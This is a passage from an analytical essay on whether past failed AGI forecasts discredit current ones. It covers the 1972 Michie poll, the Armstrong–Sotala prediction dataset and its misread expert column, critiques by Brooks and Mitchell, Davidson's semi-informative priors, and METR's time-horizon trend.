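Simon and Minsky did not persuade everyone. At a 1961 panel discussion, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce asked how long that would take and whether he would live to see it.

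Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth meeting and took part in the same panel. He thought recognising patterns or translating languages might need a different type of computer, which could be very hard to invent. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of the field's methods.

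Muehlhauser found few other sceptics among the early AI scientists, but he also found few forecasts of any kind, since most early papers don't discuss when human-level machines would arrive. Researchers who expected such machines soon had an exciting prospect to write about, so they had more reason to mention dates than those who expected them in a century.

A poll from 1972 gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of a human adult:

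| Estimate | Share of respondents | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | Up to 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The middle respondent is in the 20-to-50-year group, but the exact median depends on how one reads the answers. Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, takes it to be 50 years, since people seem to have had only five options, with nothing between 20 and 50. She notes that someone who thought 35 years might have rounded up. If that group's answers were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014.

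The researchers polled in 1972 expected a much longer wait than Simon, Minsky or Good did. When Grace compared the poll with modern surveys in 2015, most modern medians were 30 to 40 years, so the 1972 researchers were no more optimistic than their successors, and perhaps less so. Their median of 2022 was almost exactly right if the language models of 2023 count as AGI. If nothing yet counts, more than half of the respondents were too optimistic, though many of them by far less than Simon.

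Michie wrote that forecasters lacked an objective basis and that he could only record samples of opinion. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a short account from a research project on the future of AI, says that he described almost none of the poll's method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

Their caution fits what researchers were writing at the time. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. Michie pointed out that a computer could guide a spacecraft to the Moon and back because its designers had prepared for every likely situation. He thought a trip to the tobacconist was much harder, because the stairs might be blocked or the front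 door locked, and nobody could list all the possibilities in advance.

However, the 1972 poll came after sixteen years of disappointments since Dartmouth, and there is no comparable poll from 1957 or 1967, so it can't show that Simon and Minsky were unusual when they made their forecasts. The only evidence from the earlier years is weaker, such as the doubts of Shannon and Pierce.

### The boom of the 1980s

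Historians disagree about when the first "AI winter" began, or whether there was one in the 1970s. The US government stopped paying for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities after another critical report in 1973. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years. The histories Muehlhauser read agree that most researchers had realised by the mid-1970s how hard human-level AI would be.

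The boom of the early 1980s was mainly in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow job. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed but thinks people were mostly excited about useful narrow programs rather than human-level AI. The exceptions he found are weak. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough towards "genuine intelligence", but was mostly about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981, was a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers", which was a goal rather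 than a forecast and could describe machines far below the human level.

The collection of predictions that Muehlhauser used contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated trends in computing power, which had little to do with expert systems. The true count is probably higher, because Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that the collectors had missed. Still, if people had widely expected human-level AI in the 1980s, a search of the literature should have found more.

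Some researchers warned about the excitement while it was still growing. Drew McDermott, who moderated a panel in 1984, described "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in AI for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. He urged the field to discipline itself and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter", but one came anyway.

The failure of the 1980s is therefore better evidence about business forecasts than about AGI forecasts. An investor who paid too much for an expert-systems company in 1985 had overestimated the market for narrow software, and may never have had an opinion about when machines would equal people. Of the 1960s and the 1980s, only the 1960s should count as a failed prediction of AGI.

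### Ninety-five predictions in one dataset

Armstrong and Sotala looked at a larger collection of predictions, because a few famous quotations can't show whether forecasters in general were too optimistic. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it from the literature for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contained 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

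The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If a forecast gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If it gave a range, he used the midpoint, so Good's "1994 ± 10" would become 1994. If it was about superintelligence or something slightly below human level, he used its date unchanged.

This procedure makes the predictions comparable, but some of the precision is false. In an example AI Impacts later gave, "AI will come in about 100 years" becomes a wait of 100 years. "AI will come within about 100 years" could instead count as a range with a midpoint of 50, even though the two speakers probably mean nearly the same thing.

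Armstrong and Sotala found very little agreement among the 95 predictions. Gaps of fifty years were common, and seven predictions gave dates after 2100. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 had a similar spread of times between the prediction and the predicted date.

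From this they concluded that experts' forecasts had been no better than those of amateurs, and that recent predictions might well have the same flaws as the failed ones. They argued that this was to be expected, because experts do best at tasks they repeat many times with quick feedback on their mistakes. Someone who predicts the arrival of AI usually gets no feedback for decades, if ever.

### The mistake in the "expert" column

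The comparison between experts and amateurs rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column identifying experts. It did have a column for how each person made their prediction, with eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority".

Exactly 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority" and 33 did not, matching the numbers of supposed experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column. "Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert gave a date without further reasons, or that a non-expert relied on expert opinion. An AI researcher who supported his date with a model therefore counted as a non-expert.

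Five people, including Good, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts because they justified their several predictions in different ways. Goertzel was counted as a non-expert, although he has spent his career on AGI, and the *Life* journalist Darrach was counted as an expert. Repeated names account for only a little over 10% of the data, but the result still can't show whether expertise helps.

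Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them. He also widened the range to 10 to 25 years, so the new figures aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. AGI researchers, who work directly on general intelligence, were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict that it would arrive in 10 to 25 years. But Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the percentages are consistent with groups of only 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, in which case the 13% for "others" is one prediction out of eight.

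The correction removes the evidence that experts and amateurs predict alike, but it doesn't show that any of the groups was right. It leaves open whether AI researchers know more or are only more cautious. Armstrong still saw a tendency in every group except "others" to predict 10 to 25 years more often than other periods.

### Predicting AI just before one's own death

Armstrong and Sotala found that most of the forecasters they studied did not follow the Maes-Garreau law, a popular explanation for bad forecasts. According to the law, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

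A different test leads to the same conclusion. If people expected AI near the end of their lives, 70-year-old forecasters would predict a much shorter wait than 30-year-olds. But the correlation between age and predicted wait is practically zero (−0.017) in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes an edited version of the same collection. The misread column doesn't affect either test, because neither separates experts from non-experts.

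### Earlier and later predictions

AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results that the collectors had entered as one person's view, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some missing predictions.

In the edited data, forecasters before and after 2000 predicted similar waits. The exception is the six predictions from before 1980, which all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. This is fairly good evidence that the earliest public forecasters were unusually optimistic, but the calculation treats the six predictions as independent, and people in such a small field influenced one another.

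In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, AI Impacts also identifies a flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Short-range predictions fail sooner than long-range ones, so they are overrepresented among the failures to date. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2012, all three of the 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The average predicted wait is about 17 years among the failures and 20 years among all nine predictions, even though forecasters predicted the same three waits each time.

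If forecasters had kept the same habits since 1950, the 15 failed predictions should therefore have had shorter waits than the whole collection. Taken alone, the similarity between the two groups would suggest that new predictions differ from old ones. The direct comparison of predictions made before and after 2000 is better evidence, and it does show similar waits.

Predicting AI in "about 30 years" both in 1985 and in 2010 can still be a bad sign, because forecasters may be ignoring everything that happened in between. But AI Impacts notes that some reasonable beliefs stay the same as time passes. Someone who gives AI a 3% chance of arriving each year will always have a median date about 23 years ahead. She should revise the 3% if she learns something important about how hard the problem is, but the passage of time alone would not show that she was wrong.

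### Whose predictions got into the collection

The collection is not a random sample of what people in the field believed, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to say so in public, and journalists have more reason to print it. AI Impacts tested for this bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. For example, the median date was 2051 among AI researchers who made public statements after 2000, and 2062 among those whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Overall, the public statements gave dates about a decade earlier, though roughly half of the surveys showed no clear difference.

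People's choice of field may bias forecasts even more. A student who thinks human-level AI is two centuries away is less likely to make it her career than one who expects it in twenty years. AI Impacts suggests that this makes AI experts, and AGI experts especially, underestimate the wait by decades. The size of the bias is uncertain, because the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts could also come from outsiders being too pessimistic.

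The search added another bias. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s (18) and the people Kruel had interviewed (23). MIRI paid for the search, and one of its founders belonged to that circle. Researchers with contacts in other fields, such as machine learning, might have found quite different predictions.

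These biases help to explain why the famous forecasts and the 1972 poll look so different. The edited collection has only six predictions from before 1980, and the unedited one had eleven besides the poll. Grace counts 63 respondents in the poll. They had chosen to work in or near AI, so they were probably more hopeful than computer scientists in general, but only about a quarter of them expected human-level machines within 20 years.

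Simon, Minsky and Good predicted AGI too early, even if it exists today. But they were a few prominent people who chose to publish dates, and by 1972 most of their colleagues expected a much longer wait. We don't know whether most researchers had shared their optimism ten years earlier, because nobody seems to have surveyed them then.

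## The case that present forecasts repeat the old error

Some critics of today's forecasts think they know why Simon, Minsky and Good were wrong, and they see the same causes at work now. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Earlier experts predicted human-level AI too early.
2. The causes of their error still affect people who forecast AI.
3. Present forecasts are therefore probably too early as well.

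Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has made a similar argument since the 1980s. In *AI: great expectations* (Brooks, 1988), a trade magazine column, he wrote that every so often a new technique appears and people "stumble over themselves, convinced that the key to intelligence has been unlocked". His examples were factory robots, expert systems and neural networks, which were then in their second boom. When he republished the column in 2025, he added that believers in generative AI and humanoid robots were doing the same.

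The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described the same pattern in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). In an "AI spring", apparent breakthroughs lead to bold predictions and heavy investment, then progress stalls and another AI winter follows. She expected the cycle to continue because researchers still understood too little about intelligence to judge how far away AGI was. She blamed the overconfidence on four fallacies: that narrow intelligence leads smoothly to general intelligence, that what is easy for people is easy for machines, that a program has the abilities its name suggests, and that intelligence is all in the brain.

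In an essay on seven common mistakes in predicting AI, Brooks (2017) wrote that AGI is "of course" possible in principle but much further away than most pundits claim. He also cited Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

The first premise holds for the famous forecasters, though less clearly for the researchers polled in 1972. Whether someone looks like an optimist can depend on which quotation is chosen. Mitchell's list of early optimists includes Shannon, who in 1961 expected a robot "not too far from" those of science fiction within 10 or 15 years, but he was also one of the doubters at that year's panel discussion. The second premise is more disputed, and each alleged cause needs its own assessment.

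### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who criticised the field in 1965, borrowed the term "first-step fallacy" from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel to describe the belief that any improvement in a program is progress along a continuous path to real intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

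Mitchell finds the same language in later decades. People called the chess computer Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its question-answering system Watson a first step into a new era of computing, and OpenAI's GPT-3 was described as a step towards general intelligence. In her view and Dreyfus's, AI has always lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge that lets people cope with unfamiliar situations.

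After reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, Muehlhauser concluded that its criticisms of 1960s AI methods were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He had expected to agree with some histories of AI that Dreyfus was badly misinformed. AI researchers hardly responded to the report, and those who did often misrepresented it. Muehlhauser guesses that he could have shared the optimism of the time after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with the sceptics after more than 40. He admits that he can't be sure, because he read the report already knowing what happened in the next fifty years.

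If he is right, the early forecasters' mistake was avoidable, and a careful forecaster today might avoid it too. But Dreyfus's criticisms do not automatically apply to current systems. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer that follows hand-written symbolic rules, whereas today's neural networks learn from data. Mitchell replies that neural networks also break down in new situations, though for a different reason. Expert systems did so because the specialists who supplied the rules relied on common sense they never wrote down, while neural networks do so because they learn shortcuts, statistical patterns that give the right answer on familiar data but not elsewhere.

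A better reply is that some first steps do lead to the goal. In 1962 Bernard Widrow of Stanford described a small neural network with 102 weights, the numbers that a network changes as it learns. He planned one with about 1,500, and he hoped for a computer that people would teach in their own language instead of programming. In 1988 Brooks used this as an example of absurd hype. In 2025 he conceded that he had overstated Widrow's claims and that Widrow had been "directionally right", because people now ask language models in plain English to write programs. But getting there took decades of research by thousands of people and, on Brooks's estimate, more than a billion times as many weights.

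Widrow's network was therefore a real step towards today's systems, but anyone who had expected those systems by 1970 would have been wrong by half a century. A forecaster can be right about the direction of progress and still commit the first-step fallacy by underestimating how far there is to go. To estimate that distance, she needs to know whether, and how quickly, progress on the tasks a system was built for carries over to other tasks.

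### Mistaking a hard test for intelligence

Another mistake is to assume that what is hard for people must be hard for a machine, and that a machine that can do it must be nearly able to do the rest. The best-known example is the early researchers' belief that great chess held the key to all thought. Mitchell cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult and very hard to make it see and move like a one-year-old. He attributed this to a billion years of evolution in perception and movement, which lets people do both without noticing the difficulty.

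Forecasters still made this mistake long after Deep Blue. Simon had claimed that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, roughly the time it takes to recognise one's mother. In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote that if a person can do a mental task in under a second, AI could probably automate it "now or in the near future". Mitchell argues that both men treated unconscious thought as simple because it is quick.

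Names can cause a similar error. The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that programmers who call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may fool themselves into thinking it understands. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anybody could tell what it did. Mitchell extends his complaint to benchmarks. Machines have beaten people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation test, and headlines announced that computers understood language better than people. The test covers only a small part of what its name suggests, and a system can do well on such tests by using shortcuts.

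However, the sceptics have also misjudged which tasks are hard. Shannon counted language translation among his hard cases in 1961, but Mitchell lists it among the things that are relatively easy for machines. She put carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, four years before GPT-4.5 succeeded in the San Diego experiment. Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student after one month of classes. By 2025 he was calling programming one of the more consistently successful uses of language models.

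These surprises show that people misjudge the difficulty of tasks in both directions, which is a reason for forecasts to give a wider range of dates rather than later ones. They don't prove that the systems are close to AGI, since conversation and programming, like chess, may turn out not to require general intelligence.

The sceptics' forecasts have held up best on physical skills. In 2018 Brooks predicted that a robot able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028. In January 2026 he saw no general solution in sight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026). This evidence matters less under definitions of AGI that leave out physical tasks, as several of the main ones do.

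Mitchell would not accept that leaving them out makes AGI easier. She argues that even abstract concepts rest on bodily experience, and she cites evidence that the brain's structures for thinking are closely linked to those for sensing and moving. This is good evidence about how people think but weaker evidence about what a machine needs, because a machine might develop the same ability in another way, much as Deep Blue played chess without thinking like a grandmaster.

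### Work and missing ideas

Many forecasts of AGI have been based on computing power. Mitchell quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that the brain has trillions of connections while the largest networks of the time had only billions, and who trusted hardware engineers to close the gap. Brooks thinks the steady growth of computing power misled the field. Mitchell also quotes him as saying that researchers kept thinking they were making progress, "but maybe we haven't been".

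Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from "insight", meaning a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well. Video games often come out late, but their announced release dates are rarely absurd, even though making a game takes plenty of creative work. Insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, although they know exactly what they have to prove. AI researchers may not even know what kind of insight they need. Armstrong and Sotala therefore accept a forecast based on computing power only if the forecaster has shown that AGI needs no new ideas, and they found that forecasters often skip this step.

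Stuart Russell, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, thinks AGI does need new ideas. In a February 2026 Hindustan Times interview, *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he says he has never believed that larger language models and more computing power will produce real intelligence. Brooks made a related claim in 1988. He doubted that intelligence has a single explanation and expected researchers to have to work out a vast collection of simpler processes one by one.

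A forecaster who accepts Russell's view still needs to know how many breakthroughs are missing and how often they come to estimate a date. Suppose researchers must make them in order, with a 10% chance of the next one each year and never more than one in a year. If one is missing, the chance of AGI within 10 years is about 65%. If three are missing, it is about 7% within 10 years and 59% within 30. Nobody knows how many are missing or how often they come, so "several" missing breakthroughs could mean a wide range of dates.

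Because ideas are unpredictable, a missing one might take a century or might be published next month. Armstrong and Sotala add that several different ideas might each be enough, which would shorten the expected wait, though they would want good grounds for assuming so. Their distinction is a sound objection to narrow forecasts, such as a date given to within a year or two. It supports a late date only if there is also reason to think that many ideas are missing or that they come slowly.

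### Forecasting without feedback

Armstrong and Sotala blame poor forecasts partly on the lack of feedback. They think forecasters could compensate by breaking the problem into parts, making interim predictions, or turning their reasoning into an explicit model, since a simple model built from experts' own criteria often predicts better than the experts do. A surprisingly large number of the forecasters in their collection did none of these things.

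In 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until he was 95. In January 2026 he judged that they had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic", according to the Los Angeles Times. For example, he had predicted a permanent colony on Mars no earlier than 2036 and now says no earlier than 2050.

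His record deserves respect, but it can't show that he is well calibrated about AGI. Many of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, and these can fail only if it happens sooner. For example, he expects a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048, and he will be right even if it arrives in 2100 or never. Someone who chose very late dates for everything would have a perfect record until one of the events came before its date.

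In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks announced that he was retiring the long tables, partly because many things had gone in directions nobody expected in 2018. He will keep his yearly updates on three areas of technology and add five newer predictions, one of which is about large language models, according to the contents of his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

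Many AGI forecasts now give dates only a few years ahead, so feedback on them may come sooner. Forecasters will learn little from it if they change the definition of AGI when the date arrives. Brooks says this happened with self-driving cars. The term once meant a car that took people where they asked to go, with no driver on board and nobody steering it remotely, and he accuses promoters of quietly redefining it to mean something less capable.

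### Incentives

When funding was hard to get, researchers exaggerated their forecasts, according to Patrick Winston, who led MIT's AI laboratory. "[We] found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", he said in a 1982 magazine interview that Muehlhauser quotes. Armstrong and Sotala describe a subtler incentive. A researcher who predicts AI in 15 to 25 years gets credit for working on something important, but will probably have retired before anyone can prove her wrong.

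That explanation fits today's company forecasts poorly, because the forecasters will still be in public life when the predicted dates pass, and their incentives are more immediate. Gary Marcus calls the present investment "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He says he has heard for 25 years that developers would solve the remaining problems next year with a little more data. In the same article, Brockman puts himself at "70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI, but doesn't say what the percentage measures. A few months later, he declared that OpenAI had reached AGI.

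One person's forecasts can also change within months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AGI was 5 to 10 years away, and that summer he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compares the two statements and agrees with the January estimate. Hassabis may have changed his estimate in an honest response to new results, but his statements alone don't show which ones. He is not simply promoting AGI, since in the January interview he objected to it becoming "a marketing term" and insisted on a definition that would require a system to be capable of something like Einstein's discovery of general relativity.

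Attention, like money, can be an incentive. In the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, complains that "AI" was no longer enough for people, so they began to talk about AGI and now talk about superintelligence. He adds that young employees who resign from AI companies with dramatic warnings know they will attract attention.

Critics have incentives too. Marcus is well known because he disagrees with the industry, and Brooks is the chief technology officer of a company whose warehouse robots may compete with the humanoid robots he criticises. These incentives aren't a reason to dismiss their arguments. They are a reason to give little weight to claims made without evidence, and the same applies to the industry's forecasts. If a chief executive predicts a date for AGI without giving reasons, the prediction adds almost nothing to what we already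 knew, but it doesn't make AGI less likely to arrive by that date.

Russell also thinks investors have already put in 50 times what the Manhattan Project cost. He thinks the bubble will burst unless the missing breakthroughs come, because present technology can't earn the returns investors expect. Such a crash, like the expert-systems bust of the 1980s, would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, though it would leave researchers with less money for it.

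### From past failure to a later date

Past failures are a reason to distrust the methods that produced them, but they do not by themselves show that AGI is distant. Every technology that took longer than expected had a record of failed predictions before it arrived. If a man has announced every morning for ten days that his parcel will arrive that day, his announcement on the eleventh morning is worthless, but this doesn't mean that the parcel is a month away. To estimate when it will come, one has to ask the courier or find out how long such parcels usually take.

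One can also correct a biased forecast instead of ignoring it. Simon and Newell expected a computer chess champion in 10 years, but it took 40, four times as long. Turing's forecast of 50 years took about 75, one and a half times as long. If today's forecasters make errors of the same size, a forecast of AGI in 5 years should be changed to roughly 8 to 20 years. The true correction could be larger, because both of these predictions came true. Simon also predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, and 66 years later they still cannot.

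This correction relies on a few famous cases, so its numbers are not a reliable forecast. But it does show how long a delay the argument from past failure can support. Even if forecasters are as over-optimistic as Simon was about chess, a machine predicted for 2031 would arrive in 2046. That would be late for an investor, but a person who is now 30 would still be well within working age then.

### Seventy years without success

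Tom Davidson took a different outside view for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), ignoring the forecasts and considering only how long people have tried to build AGI. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that AGI had not yet arrived. He then asks what chance she should give AGI of arriving in the coming years.

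Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from a run of past trials. He treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 70 years without AGI, the chance for the next year is 1/72. But at the founding of the field, when n = 0, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Those odds are unreasonably high for an ambitious research project.

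Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the starting value. In the simplest version of his model, if the chance in the first year was 1/N, then after n failures the chance in the next year is

1/(N + n)

It is as if she had seen N trials before the work began, one of which succeeded. Each real year of failure adds one more trial, so the single success becomes a smaller share of the total.

Davidson's central starting value is 1/300. After 70 failures, next year's chance is 1/(300 + 70) = 1/370, or about 0.27%. To find the chance over the next 20 years, first multiply the chances of failing in each year:

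369/370 × 370/371 × 371/372 × … × 388/389 = 369/389

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves only the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 369/389 = 20/389, or about 5%.

The 70 failures have only reduced the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370, or by about a fifth. Someone who thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take centuries has little to learn from 70 years without it. The same formula gives these results for other starting values:

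| Chance in the first year | Chance within 20 years, as seen in 1956 | Next year's chance after 70 failures | Chance within the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 95% | 1/72 | 22% |
| 1/50 | 29% | 1/120 | 14% |
| 1/100 | 17% | 1/170 | 11% |
| 1/300 | 6% | 1/370 | 5% |
| 1/1,000 | 2% | 1/1,070 | 2% |

The failure to build AGI so far should sharply lower the forecasts only of people who began with very high hopes, like Simon. For everyone else, a low chance of AGI soon comes mainly from the chance they assumed at the start. Davidson draws the same conclusion from his model, in which past failure is not strong evidence that AGI won't arrive soon. Someone who gives it a very low chance must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

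### Which past cases to compare

The starting value has to come from other cases, and different cases give different values. Davidson used four groups:

- **Ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build.** His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but he had picked them from fields that succeeded. He derives a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.
- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** There have been perhaps two in history, which suggests a value below 1/130.
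- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Researchers solve about one in 170 of the open ones each year.
- **Other transformative technologies that people are trying to build now.** If AGI's starting value were high, theirs should be high as well, and the model would predict an implausible number of revolutions each decade. This suggests a value below 1/100.

Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's figures could differ from his by a factor of three or more. He considers the first group the most informative and the conjectures the least, although the data on conjectures are the best. The conjectures are still evidence against the claim that ideas are wholly unpredictable, because a large group of them is resolved at a fairly steady rate, even though no one can say when a particular one will be.

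The unit used to measure effort matters as much as the comparison. As of the end of 2020, Davidson's model gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 if effort was measured in calendar years, 8% if it was measured in years of work by researchers, and 15% if it was measured in computing power used to develop AI. The last two figures were higher because research work and computing power were growing so fast that he expected a large share of all the effort in the field's history to fall in the next few years. Weighing these versions together, he put the chance at about 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

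The model faces good objections. A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of Davidson's report, argues that a "first trial" is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability. The chance of success is also unlikely to have been the same in 1957 as in 2026, and Davidson accepts that it wasn't. He compared his model with others in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those gave much lower chances in the first years, but after a few decades the yearly chances agreed to within a factor of two. He says this check is not conclusive.

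### What evidence would change the estimate

The 5% figure deliberately leaves out everything known about AI systems themselves, which Davidson admits some people consider the most important evidence. Bayes' rule can add it by multiplying the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI is near than if it isn't. A chance of 20/389 means odds of 20 to 369. If today's systems are ten times as likely to exist if AGI is less than 20 years away than if it isn't, the odds become 200 to 369, and the chance rises from 5% to about 35%. If they are equally likely either way, the chance stays at 5%.

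Brooks and Mitchell can be read as arguing that this multiplier is close to one. If every boom has produced impressive programs, and past booms ended without AGI, another impressive program is weak evidence that AGI is near. The strength of their case depends on whether the new evidence is of the same kind as the old. A record score on one test would be the same kind of evidence as Deep Blue's victory. A system that kept improving at work nobody had trained it for would be a different kind, because past booms ended when programs failed at such work. A run of accurate, dated predictions about AI capabilities would also be a different kind, if the forecasters used the same method to predict AGI. If scores collapsed whenever testers changed the tasks slightly, or if progress stopped while spending on computing power kept rising, the estimate should stay near its starting point or fall below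 it.

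## The case that present forecasts rest on better evidence

The programs that Herbert Simon could point to in 1957 each did one small job, and nobody had measured how fast programs were improving. Now a single language model can draft a contract, repair a program and solve olympiad problems, though not always well. Researchers have also measured the rate of improvement by testing models released since 2019 on a common set of tasks.

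Forecasters who extend a measured trend can also check within months whether new results fit it. This gives them some of the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing from earlier forecasts.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

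They measured it in four steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of about an hour is to write a program that converts data files after working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.
2. They timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks that nobody had completed under timing, researchers estimated the length.
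3. They ran each model about eight times on each task and scored the results automatically.
4. They fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures.

The curve has this form:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is how long the task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2. A model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.7 would complete about 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

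In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, which changed the estimates somewhat. These are some of its values:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
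| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Using the larger set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates were about four months, including one from Anthropic and one from the UK AI Security Institute, which used the horizon at 80% success.

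The growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for machines, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would hardly change. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) also point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR fits the curves without using release dates, so the method does not assume exponential growth.

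### Capability scores and computing power

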